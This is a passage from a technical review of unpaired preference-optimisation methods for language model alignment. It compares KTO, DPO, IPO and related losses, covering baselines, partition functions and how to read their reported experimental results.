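If z0 mainly positions the logistic function, other quantities could replace the KL divergence. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) train the policy as a classifier of good and bad responses, with the implicit reward as the classifier's score. They prove that the classifier's logistic loss is always greater than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, so lowering it also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

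How close the ceiling lies depends on the baseline. With implicit rewards r_w and r_l and a baseline b, the gap depends on

e^(−(r_w − b)) + e^(r_l − b),

which is smallest when b is halfway between the two rewards. If the rewards are 3 and 1, this quantity is 2.8 with a baseline of zero and 0.7 with a baseline of 2. For unpaired data, Jung and colleagues use the midpoint between the average implicit reward of desirable responses and that of undesirable ones, smoothed over time.

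Adding this midpoint baseline to a classifier that had none raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses from 12.2 to 13.8 per cent. The gain was slightly smaller, from 14.8 to 16.2 per cent, with a correction for differences between the prompts that attract good and bad ratings. These comparisons test the midpoint against zero but not against KTO's KL estimate, because KTO also has a different loss function.

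A midpoint baseline can hide a shift of probability away from the rated responses. In the earlier three-response example, policies A and B had the same margin, but B had moved 99 per cent of its probability to a response outside the dataset. The midpoint falls along with the two rated responses, so the classifier's loss is the same for both policies. KTO's baseline cannot fall below zero, so with β = 1 the average KTO loss is lower for A (0.44) than for B (0.50).

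Setting z0 to zero hardly changes those figures. The preference for A comes from comparing the desirable response's probability with its original value, and a loss with any fixed baseline would make the same comparison. At β = 1, however, the weight on the desirable response under policy B is only 0.007, so KTO would correct the problem very slowly.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, use the average log ratio of the matched examples in each batch as the baseline. Their models generate text by repeatedly refining a whole sequence, so the researchers can only estimate a bound on each response's log-probability, and a separate KL estimate would take a lot of computation. They prove that, among baselines shared by the whole batch, this average minimises the variance that estimating the bound adds to the scores. Their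 trained model beat its starting version in 65.9 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3 per cent on another, with ties taken into account. These results show that the KTO loss can work without a KL estimate, though they measure the whole method and not the baseline alone.

A batch average depends on the mix of labels. If desirable responses have a log ratio of 5 nats and undesirable ones −5, the average is zero for balanced data but −4 when one response in ten is desirable. In the second case, desirable responses are 9 nats above the baseline and undesirable ones are 1 nat below it. Jung and colleagues' midpoint is zero in both cases.

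Hugging Face offers a loss for unpaired data that drops the baseline, and so needs no KL estimate, and recommends it when the desirable responses are better than what the model would normally write.

Other work keeps or extends KTO's KL reference point. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) rate each step of a mathematical solution as well as its final answer, and give the steps their own KL reference point. They write that this prevents the model from gaining reward merely by diverging from the reference model. Like the argument about blunt increases, this claim describes the value of the loss more accurately than its gradient. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps KTO's original reference point when it scores whole programs.

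### Humanline training

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, takes up a part of prospect theory that KTO had left out, the distortion of probabilities. It argues that training should favour responses in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be. Liu et al. cannot measure these perceptions for text, so they assume that the distortion has the same shape as in experiments with money.

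Every k steps, the practical method replaces the reference model with the policy from just before the latest update. It also limits each token's log ratio to a fixed range, usually −1.5 to 1.5 nats, before computing the loss. Tokens whose log ratios fall outside this range contribute no gradient. The KTO version applies the same limit to the mismatched pairs used to estimate z0.

The first change alters what z0 measures. With k = 1, the log ratios and the KL estimate cover only the latest update, not the distance from the starting model. Most scores should stay close to zero, where KTO's weights are largest. The logistic function no longer limits drift accumulated over many steps, so the size and number of updates matter more. Liu and colleagues report that replacing the reference frequently makes training less stable. In their mathematics experiments, which used a different loss, replacing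 it at every step caused the reward to collapse.

They tested the KTO version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer responses.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline KTO | 17.4 | 14.1 | 1,658 |
| Offline KTO with humanline | 22.2 | 14.7 | 1,407 |
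| Online KTO | 22.5 | 19.5 | 1,744 |
| Online KTO with humanline | 22.8 | 18.8 | 1,663 |

The humanline version closes almost the whole gap between offline and online KTO on the length-controlled measure, but very little of it on the raw measure, because its responses are much shorter. When the offline responses came from Gemma-2-9B instead, the length-controlled measure improved from 18.1 to 22.2 per cent and the raw measure from 15.3 to 20.3 per cent.

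The humanline run also clipped gradients at a threshold four times as high as ordinary offline KTO's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two changes. In separate tests, Liu and colleagues found that replacing the reference model produced most of the improvement, but that matching online training also required the limit on log ratios. The results support moving the reference model during training more directly than they support the psychological explanation, because an update rule can work well whether or not it resembles human perception.

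## What a pair of responses supplies that a single rating does not

KTO needs a reference point because a rating of one response leaves the partition function Z(x) in the calculation. At the RLHF optimum, every response satisfies

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) = β log Z(x).

A single rating gives information about the reward r(x, y), but the right change in the response's probability also depends on V(x), which raters don't report. V(x) cancels when DPO or IPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

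### Easy prompts and lenient raters

V(x) reflects how well the reference model already does on a prompt. It lies between the average and the highest reward of the reference model's responses, closer to the average when β is large and closer to the highest when β is small.

Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad responses have a reward of 0, and β = 1. The reference model answers an easy prompt well 90 per cent of the time and a hard prompt well 10 per cent of the time.

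| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Target log ratio of a good response (nats) | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Target log ratio of a bad response (nats) | −0.93 | −0.16 |
| Target margin between them (nats) | 1 | 1 |

The probability of a good response should rise from 0.10 to 0.23 on the hard prompt, but only from 0.90 to 0.96 on the easy one. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases. The margin is 1 nat for both prompts, so using a comparison requires no information about difficulty.

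Using one baseline for both prompts gives targets that no policy can meet, because a policy's probabilities for each prompt must sum to 1. With the average of the two values, 0.55, as the baseline, the target probabilities sum to 1.47 for the easy prompt and 0.68 for the hard one.

Raters cause a similar problem. A lenient rater scores everything higher, so a single high score could be due to the response, the prompt or the rater. If one rater compares both responses, the leniency cancels along with V(x), but differences in taste between raters remain. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal hidden groups of raters with different preferences, and that detecting these groups requires rankings of three or more responses.

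Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the Bradley–Terry preferences. If the reference point stays fixed, however, it does change the values that KTO's value function assigns to those rewards. They conclude that we cannot tell from preferences alone how satisfied people are with a response. The result is also an argument against single ratings, because switching to a more lenient rater changes the values without changing which response is best.

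### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison does not record whether either response was acceptable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, responses with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same preferences as responses with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. Separate ratings could show that both responses in the first pair were good and both in the second were bad.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, argue that this loss of information leads to conflicting updates. If both responses are better than what the policy currently writes, raising the probability of both could improve it, but a pairwise loss raises one and lowers the other. The refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, described above, show the potential harm of training a model to prefer one refusal to another, which made it refuse less often. A label recording only whether the model refused would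 have been the same for both responses.

Single ratings are also easier to collect. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) note that users naturally rate one response at a time, whereas comparisons usually require paid raters. They add that choosing between two strong responses gets harder as models improve. On a difficult programming task, every attempt may fail, leaving no good response to prefer.

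Splitting a preference pair into two ratings does not show whether each response is good on its own. Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs this way for much of their training data, labelling each preferred response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. They call this assumption naive, since the rejected response may also have been good.

### Learning a baseline for each prompt

KTO uses one estimate of its reference point z0 for a group of examples, which Richemond and colleagues describe as assuming a constant partition function across the batch. Jindal and colleagues' batch average has the same limitation. Sharing the estimate does limited harm in KTO because z0 affects only the weight on each example, but in a loss that sets a numerical target for each response, an error in the baseline changes the target itself.

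Richemond and colleagues propose such a loss, called direct reward optimisation (DRO), in which a second neural network learns V(x) alongside the policy:

L(π, V) = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ].

The loss is zero when π is the RLHF optimum and V(x) = β log Z(x). This is the only minimum if the behaviour policy and the reference model can produce the same responses. A loss of zero then fixes the policy's probabilities up to a factor that depends on V(x), and these probabilities sum to one only if V(x) = β log Z(x).

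The condition on coverage matters as much here as for IPO. If the dataset has one response per prompt and V can take any value for each prompt, then V(x) can be chosen to make the loss zero for any policy. DRO can learn from such data only because the value network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Its predicted baseline for one prompt therefore depends partly on ratings for similar prompts, so a response can still score above or below that baseline.

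Richemond and colleagues also show that DRO is close to a pairwise method. Fully optimising V before each policy update turns the loss into half the variance of r − β log( π/π_ref ) across responses to the same prompt. Estimating this variance takes at least two responses, and the two-response version compares the difference in their rewards with β times the difference in their log ratios. Replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives the IPO loss.

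An error in V matters more when β is small. Their bound on the resulting error in a response's log-probability is

(2/β) · max | error in V(x) · ( 1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |,

where the maximum is over responses. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in V could shift a log-probability by up to 2 nats, even if the policy never gives a response more than twice its probability under μ. The bound is zero when the policy equals μ. In online reinforcement learning, a baseline that depends only on the prompt does not bias the average update, but with a fixed dataset a wrong baseline does.

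DRO's loss penalises a squared log ratio over the dataset's responses. This penalty has the same limits as the offline penalty in DPO and IPO, so DRO does not restore the KL penalty either.

The best evidence for a prompt-specific baseline is an ablation on T5 models with 770 million parameters. With separate networks for the policy and the baseline, the trained model beat its starting version in 76.6 per cent of comparisons when the baseline V was prompt-specific, and in 72.1 per cent when V was a single number for the whole batch. When one network produced both outputs, the figures were 55.5 and 57.6 per cent, so the prompt-specific baseline helped only when a separate network learned it. DRO also beat KTO in a direct comparison, but that test counted a response as desirable if its reward was above the batch average, so KTO's labels partly reflected prompt difficulty.

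*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) raises a different objection to DRO. DRO treats the whole response as one action, so it combines the rewards for each step of a solution into a single total and loses the information about which step earned which reward.

### Balancing the prompts

Jung and colleagues deal with prompt effects by reweighting the data instead of learning a baseline. Their classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss only if the good and bad ratings come from the same mix of prompts. In their example, a deployed model writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up ratings are on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down ratings are on coding prompts. A classifier could then separate the two groups largely by topic.

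Their method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), multiplies the loss on each bad response by

P(thumbs-up | x) / P(thumbs-down | x).

A small text-embedding model and logistic regressions estimate these probabilities from the prompt alone. If responses to a prompt get a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time, a bad response to it has a weight of 4. If the rate is 20 per cent, the weight is 0.25. BCO therefore gives the least weight to failures on prompts where the model usually fails, which may be the failures developers most want to fix.

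To test the weights, Jung and colleagues took most good responses from one group of tasks and most bad responses from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both a good and a bad response. When a quarter of prompts had both, the unweighted classifier and KTO performed worse than the starting model on the tasks that supplied most of the bad responses, while BCO performed better. Training without the weights probably made the model worse at those tasks in general, instead of teaching it which answers to avoid.

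It is less clear that matching the two sets of prompts causes the improvement. Jung and colleagues also tried weights that are largest for prompts with evenly mixed ratings, and these beat the unweighted version too. Weighting the good responses instead of the bad ones should match the prompts equally well, but it gave the best result on one dataset and did worse than no weights on another. Emphasising prompts with both good and bad ratings may explain much of the gain.

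### Choosing a reward for which Z is known

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the unknown partition function by changing the reward. They begin by noting that Z(x) depends on the reference model's responses only through their rewards:

Z(x) = E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ], with y drawn from π_ref.

This average is hard to estimate from samples because a few very high rewards dominate it. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, most of the average comes from responses whose rewards are about 10 standard deviations above the mean. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

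Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces the reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so

Z = ∫ exp( q/β ) dq = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 ), with q from 0 to 1.

This value is the same for every prompt. The loss is then a squared error for single responses, with no baseline to learn:

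L(π) = E[ ( q − β log Z − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ].

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the policy should raise the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lower that of the rest. The target log ratio is 2.3 nats for the best response, −2.7 for the median one and −7.7 for the worst.

Quantiles also limit how far the optimum can move from the reference model. A tenth of the reference model's responses always have a quantile above 0.9, so Z is never close to 1, and a response's probability can increase by a factor of at most about 1/β. At β = 0.1 this limit is 10, whereas the raw reward between 0 and 1 in the earlier example allowed a factor of about 22,000. The coverage coefficient C at the optimum is about 5. A KL penalty can therefore give good coverage if the reward has a suitable distribution.

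QRPO also fixes the level of each log ratio, which pairwise losses leave undetermined. In the three-response example above, policies A and B had the same margin, but B's log ratios for the two rated responses were both about 4 nats lower. A loss with a known Z can distinguish the two policies. DRO might not, because its learned V(x) could rise to offset the lower log ratios.

However, QRPO does not solve the problem for ordinary thumbs-up data, because it needs a reward function to score both the training response and responses that developers generate from the reference model before training. The quantile also does not measure whether a response is acceptable, since a good answer gets a low quantile if the reference model's answers are usually better.

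Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Results improved steadily as the number increased when the training responses came from the reference model, but one to three were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model. With only one reference response, QRPO is again comparing two responses to the same prompt, because the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference response and 0 otherwise.

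In the QRPO paper's tests, QRPO generally matched or beat DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, using the best settings found for each method.

| Model | Dataset | DPO (%) | QRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B | UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 |

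On programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases passed, QRPO reached 32.7 per cent and DPO 30.2, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points. REBEL, which trains on the difference between two numerical rewards, reached 26.1 per cent, so numerical rewards alone do not explain QRPO's result. Numerical rewards may explain QRPO's weaker bias towards long answers, since REBEL also had a weaker bias despite using pairs. Matrenok and colleagues did not compare QRPO with KTO or DRO, so their results do not show which method makes the best use of single ratings.

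### Learning from bad responses alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, avoid estimating a reward altogether. Their method, preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (PMPO), maximises

α · E_good[ log π(y|x) ] − (1 − α) · E_bad[ log π(y|x) ] − β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ),

where the first two averages are over good and bad responses and α sets the balance between them. Unlike DPO, IPO and KTO, PMPO has an explicit KL penalty, though on the forward divergence instead of the reverse one used in RLHF.

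The penalty follows from the goal of reproducing the reference model's distribution with the bad responses filtered out. Good responses are direct samples from this filtered distribution, so maximising their likelihood is enough. Bad responses only show what to remove, so reconstructing the rest also requires the reference model's full distribution, which the KL term supplies.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raters have marked only the third as bad. The filtered distribution is 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The table shows where gradient training ends when α = 0 and each response has its own parameter.

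| β | First response | Second response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Without the KL penalty, training pushes the bad response's probability towards zero, but it does the same to the second response, which nobody criticised. As the bad response becomes less likely, the other responses gain in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely one's lead grows. In a language model, that response could be any text that nobody has rated. If β, the weight on the penalty, is too large, the bad response keeps much of its probability.

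The correct β in this example is 5 because one in five of the reference model's responses is bad. In general, with α = 0, it is 1 divided by the share of bad responses. That share is another unknown quantity that depends on the prompt, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a single β for all prompts. KTO's loss would at least flatten as a bad response became very unlikely, but it would not direct the lost probability to good text.

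Their experiments support the need for the penalty. On simulated control tasks, learning from bad actions alone worked only with β above 1, while learning from good actions alone worked at every value tested, including zero. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the same pattern. But the language model experiments were online. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model marked the best two as good and the other two as bad. The labels therefore came from comparisons within a prompt, which removed most of the prompt effect.

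An offline robotics experiment in stacking objects is closer to learning from isolated ratings, because each recorded situation had only one action, labelled good or bad. Imitating all 140,000 recorded episodes earned an average reward of 24. Adding only the good labels from 40,000 of those episodes raised it to 26, adding only the bad labels raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The imitation term replaced the KL penalty by keeping the policy close to the rest of the data. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

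### When raters contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO also handles disagreement better than DPO. Their theorem concerns a prompt with two possible responses, where a share p of raters, more than half, prefers y_a and the rest prefer y_b. DPO's optimal odds are

π(y_a)/π(y_b) = ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y_a)/π_ref(y_b).

If the reference model strongly favours y_b, DPO's optimum can favour it too, even though the majority prefers y_a. With p = 0.6 and reference probabilities of 0.1 for y_a and 0.9 for y_b, the optimum gives y_a a probability of 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.87 at β = 0.1. The two responses are equally likely at a β of about 0.18. KTO's update, by contrast, always raises the odds of y_a if the weights λ_D and λ_U are equal.

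Ethayarajh and colleagues count this against DPO, and they are right if the reference model's higher probability for y_b is a mistake that training should correct. But the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model when the evidence for a change is weak. A 60 per cent majority gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for y_a, while the reference model gives odds of 9 to 1 for y_b. At β = 1, the optimal policy combines these into odds of 6 to 1 for y_b. DPO still raises the probability of y_a above its initial 0.10, and its implicit reward ranks y_a higher. A developer who wants y_a to become the more likely response can lower β.

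The theorem also compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's updates raise the odds of y_a too, until the margin reaches 0.41/β. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof, KTO's gradient is proportional to 2p − 1, which is positive for any majority. A 60 per cent majority produces a gradient a fifth as large as a unanimous one, and a 51 per cent majority a fiftieth as large, but both eventually drive the probability of the minority's choice towards zero. The size of the majority therefore affects DPO's final margin, but only the speed at which KTO approaches its final policy.

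This result requires good and bad ratings to have equal weight. If good ratings count twice as much as bad ones, with p = 0.6 and a small β, the minority's thumbs-up votes for y_b outweigh the majority's thumbs-down votes. Training then raises the probability of both responses, and y_a settles at about 80 per cent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more alike if developers deploy such models widely. They also present the theorem as evidence that KTO handles intransitive preferences better, but the theorem covers only disagreement over a single pair, not cycles among three or more responses.

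### Mislabelled or merely difficult

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO protects against wrong labels, because it gives little weight to examples whose log ratios are far from the reference point. They suggest that this helps explain KTO's good results on public datasets, where many raters contradict one another.

KTO's protection against wrong labels takes time to appear. At the start of training, every log ratio and the reference point are zero, so mislabelled and correct examples all have the maximum weight. At β = 0.1, the weight on a response labelled desirable halves only once its log ratio is about 18 nats below the reference point. Training on that response raises its log ratio, so only updates from other examples can lower it that far. KTO can therefore give a wrong label little weight if the model learns a general pattern from the correct labels that contradicts the wrong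 one, but not if the model memorises each example separately.

An example can also have a low log ratio either because it is mislabelled or because it is difficult, so KTO could give an unusual but correct proof as little weight as a bad answer marked desirable by accident. Because of this risk of underfitting, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise or intransitivity, and KTO when they contain a lot.

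"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" does not test this prediction by varying the amount of noise. Its closest evidence is the drop in scores, described above, from giving KTO a value function like DPO's, which keeps large weights on such examples. A more direct test would flip a known share of labels and train both methods on the result. It would also need to separate errors from real disagreement, because DPO uses minority votes to decide how far the policy should move, while KTO lets the majority override them.

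## How KTO compares with DPO and IPO in experiments

In the experiments that introduced KTO in 2024, it usually matched DPO and sometimes beat it by a wide margin. Splitting a preference pair into two separate ratings for KTO discards information, so KTO should beat DPO on the same data only if its loss function compensates. Later comparisons, some of which include IPO, have produced inconsistent rankings.

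### The original comparison with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7 to 30 billion) on a mixture of three public preference datasets. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses, on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, with the ones that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets.

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. On the Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO was the only method tested that did about as well without supervised fine-tuning as with it.

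When DPO started from a model with no supervised fine-tuning, its responses became much longer, and the model sometimes went on to invent whole conversations. GPT-4 judged the responses partly on conciseness, so part of KTO's lead probably comes from ending the answer in the right place. That helps a developer who wants to skip supervised fine-tuning, but it is little evidence of how the methods compare in the more usual case, where both start from a fine-tuned model.

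The Zephyr experiments on UltraFeedback, which also included the ablations above, did start from a fine-tuned model. The last column gives results for KTO trained on only one of the two responses to each prompt.

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
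| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

The most striking result is KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K. Even if the test had only 200 questions, the standard error would be about 5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. KTO also leads clearly on BBH. The methods tie on general knowledge and programming, and DPO leads by 5.3 points on TyDiQA.

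KTO outscored DPO on GSM8K across a range of KTO settings. When Ethayarajh and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 and the weight on desirable examples from 0.5 to 2, KTO scored between 43 and 54, compared with DPO's 40. But they took DPO's settings from earlier work, and DPO barely changed the model's performance on any of the six tests. Those settings may have been poor for this model and dataset, and a search over alternatives would have shown whether they were.

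### One response per prompt, and few good responses

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO benefits from training on both responses in each pair, even though its loss never compares them. They kept only one response per prompt, which halved the UltraFeedback data, and KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K.

They repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people respond to each prompt independently. The following figures are the shares of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

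| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0 ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2 ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1 ± 3.6 |

Training KTO on only one response per prompt removed 72 per cent of the data. Its lead over DPO was then 3.1 points, about one standard error if the comparisons are independent. Even with all the data, the lead was only about 1.7 standard errors. The result is better described as a tie than a win for KTO, though a tie with so much less data is still impressive. On AlpacaEval 2, the KTO-trained Mistral models scored higher than the DPO-trained one at every sampling temperature tested.

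In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B. At 90 per cent, one desirable example remained for every ten undesirable ones, so they raised the weight on each desirable example to 13.33, which made the desirable examples together count for a third more than the undesirable ones. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full dataset. This 4:3 ratio of total weights worked best on this data whichever label was in the minority, but equal totals worked better on UltraFeedback.

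DPO was a weak baseline at this model size. In the same paper's earlier comparison of DPO with three older methods, preference training barely improved on supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

In all of these tests, the labels came from comparisons. A response was labelled undesirable because a rater had preferred another answer to the same prompt, even if that other answer was later discarded. Every prompt also started with both a preferred and a rejected response, so easy prompts were no more likely than hard ones to supply desirable examples. Real thumbs-up data lack this balance, which is the main difficulty with single ratings described above. The experiments therefore show that KTO can work without the second response, but not that it can work without labels derived from comparisons.

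### Human raters and GPT-4

Ethayarajh and colleagues also hired human raters to judge the Mistral models trained on OpenAssistant. They sampled 256 prompts and skipped those that needed specialist knowledge, such as programming questions, which left 214 comparisons for each method. The raters preferred KTO's response over the dataset's in 72.9 per cent of comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1 per cent. This difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the difference in GPT-4's judgements is not.

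Ethayarajh and colleagues take the larger gap among human raters as a possible sign that KTO better reflects what people value. The evidence for that is thin, because the gaps of 10.8 points for human raters and 5.2 for GPT-4 differ by only about one standard error. The human evaluation supports KTO over DPO for this model and dataset, but does not show that people and GPT-4 disagree about how much better KTO is.

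GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about many individual responses. They made the same choice in 68.7 per cent of KTO's comparisons and 65.9 per cent of DPO's. Two judges choosing independently, with the same overall win rates, would agree about 57 and 52 per cent of the time, respectively. A lead of a few points with GPT-4 as the only judge is therefore weak evidence about what people would prefer. The judges also compared each method's responses only with those in the dataset, not with the other method's.

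### Settings that suit one method and not another

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and that KTO's best rate was usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. They recommend a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO on models with about 8 billion parameters, compared with a default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. However, they ran both methods at DPO's default rate unless they stated otherwise, which by their own account should have put KTO at a disadvantage.

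*GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a new method and uses DPO, IPO and KTO as baselines, followed the opposite advice and trained KTO at a lower learning rate than DPO (1 × 10⁻⁶ against 2 × 10⁻⁶). It did so because Hugging Face's library recommends at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO at β = 0.1, on the grounds that higher rates degrade training. Batch size does not explain the conflict, because *GAW-PO* used batches of 128 examples, which would normally allow a higher rate than the batches of 32 behind the recommendation of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

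KTO also has more hyperparameters to tune. *SimPER* (2025) lists one in the loss for DPO, one for IPO and three for KTO (β and the two weights). Trying three values of each takes 3 runs for DPO or IPO and 27 for KTO, before any search over learning rates. In practice, the ratio of the two weights matters much more than their size, because Adam largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the loss. A comparison that gives every method the same number of runs covers less of KTO's range, and one that uses default settings favours the method whose defaults best suit the model.

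Even DPO alone is hard to tune fairly. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that the ranking of DPO configurations did not transfer consistently between model families. Choosing a configuration by its loss on held-out pairs was also unreliable. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the run with the lowest loss ranked 16th out of 18 on one of the paper's two summaries of downstream performance. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the lowest-loss run ranked 16th out of 19 on that summary and first on the other.

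*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) found that DPO and SimPO, a method that drops the reference model, performed similarly at their best settings but behaved very differently at other settings. A gap between two methods at a single setting may therefore reflect the setting more than the methods.

### The correction to IPO

An error in widely used code may also have affected early results for IPO. Hugging Face added IPO and KTO to its preference-training library in the release described in *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*, and corrected the IPO loss in version 0.7.11. The notes for that version, *DPO important fixes*, report that IPO gave consistent results in new experiments after the correction. Any comparison that used the library's IPO loss between those two releases may have tested a faulty version, so a poor result for IPO in such a comparison is not good evidence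 against the method.

Even in a correct implementation, the effect of IPO's β depends on whether the code sums log-probabilities over a response or averages them over tokens. *GAW-PO* set IPO's β to 0.1, the same value as for DPO, because the IPO paper gives no recipe for training language models. That value regularises IPO much more strongly than DPO if the code sums, and much more weakly if it averages. Readers therefore cannot tell how strongly IPO was regularised from a table that reports only "β = 0.1".

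This matters for most published tables that include IPO, since researchers proposing a new method have little reason to search carefully for the best version of an older one. Ethayarajh and colleagues left IPO out of their comparisons, so the ranking of all three methods relies on other researchers' work.

### Three-way comparisons with shared code

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO, IPO and KTO using the same code, data and optimiser, changing only the loss. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, and the preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the training problems in GSM8K. Every method used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved.

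| Parameters | Before | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 49.1 | 52.2 | 51.2 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 |

The three methods tie on the smallest model. At 1.5 billion parameters, IPO and KTO are ahead of DPO by 2 to 3 points, and at 7 billion they are behind by about the same amount or slightly more. (A model with 3 billion parameters gave KTO 15.3 per cent and DPO 14.4, but the scores there mostly reflect answers in the wrong format.)

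Size may not be the cause of the reversal. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model differently, using low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In a test on the 3-billion-parameter model, this made little difference to DPO, but the test did not include IPO or KTO. The 7-billion-parameter results also have no real repeats, because a software fault gave every run the same order of training data regardless of its random seed, and Li reran only the smaller models after finding it. With 1,319 test problems, DPO's lead of 3.6 points over KTO is about 2.4 standard errors, counting only variation from the choice of problems and not variation between training runs.

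Li also compared DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. IPO averaged 52.4 per cent, KTO 50.5 and DPO 49.8, and no alternative was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of tests. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of only about 1 point and that developers can safely stay with DPO.

The experiment is too small to support such a firm conclusion. DPO's five scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation in both methods, a difference would have to reach about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so the experiment would usually miss a useful gain of 3 points. IPO's lead of 2.6 points could be real or noise. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value in all five runs, which raises doubts about how independent those runs were.

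Any differences between the losses on GSM8K, the training task, did not carry over to the other tests. On three tests of general reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 59.2 per cent after DPO, 59.3 after IPO and 59.4 after KTO, compared with 59.3 before any of them. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, it scored 26.6 after KTO and 26.5 after DPO.

### A benchmark with equal searches

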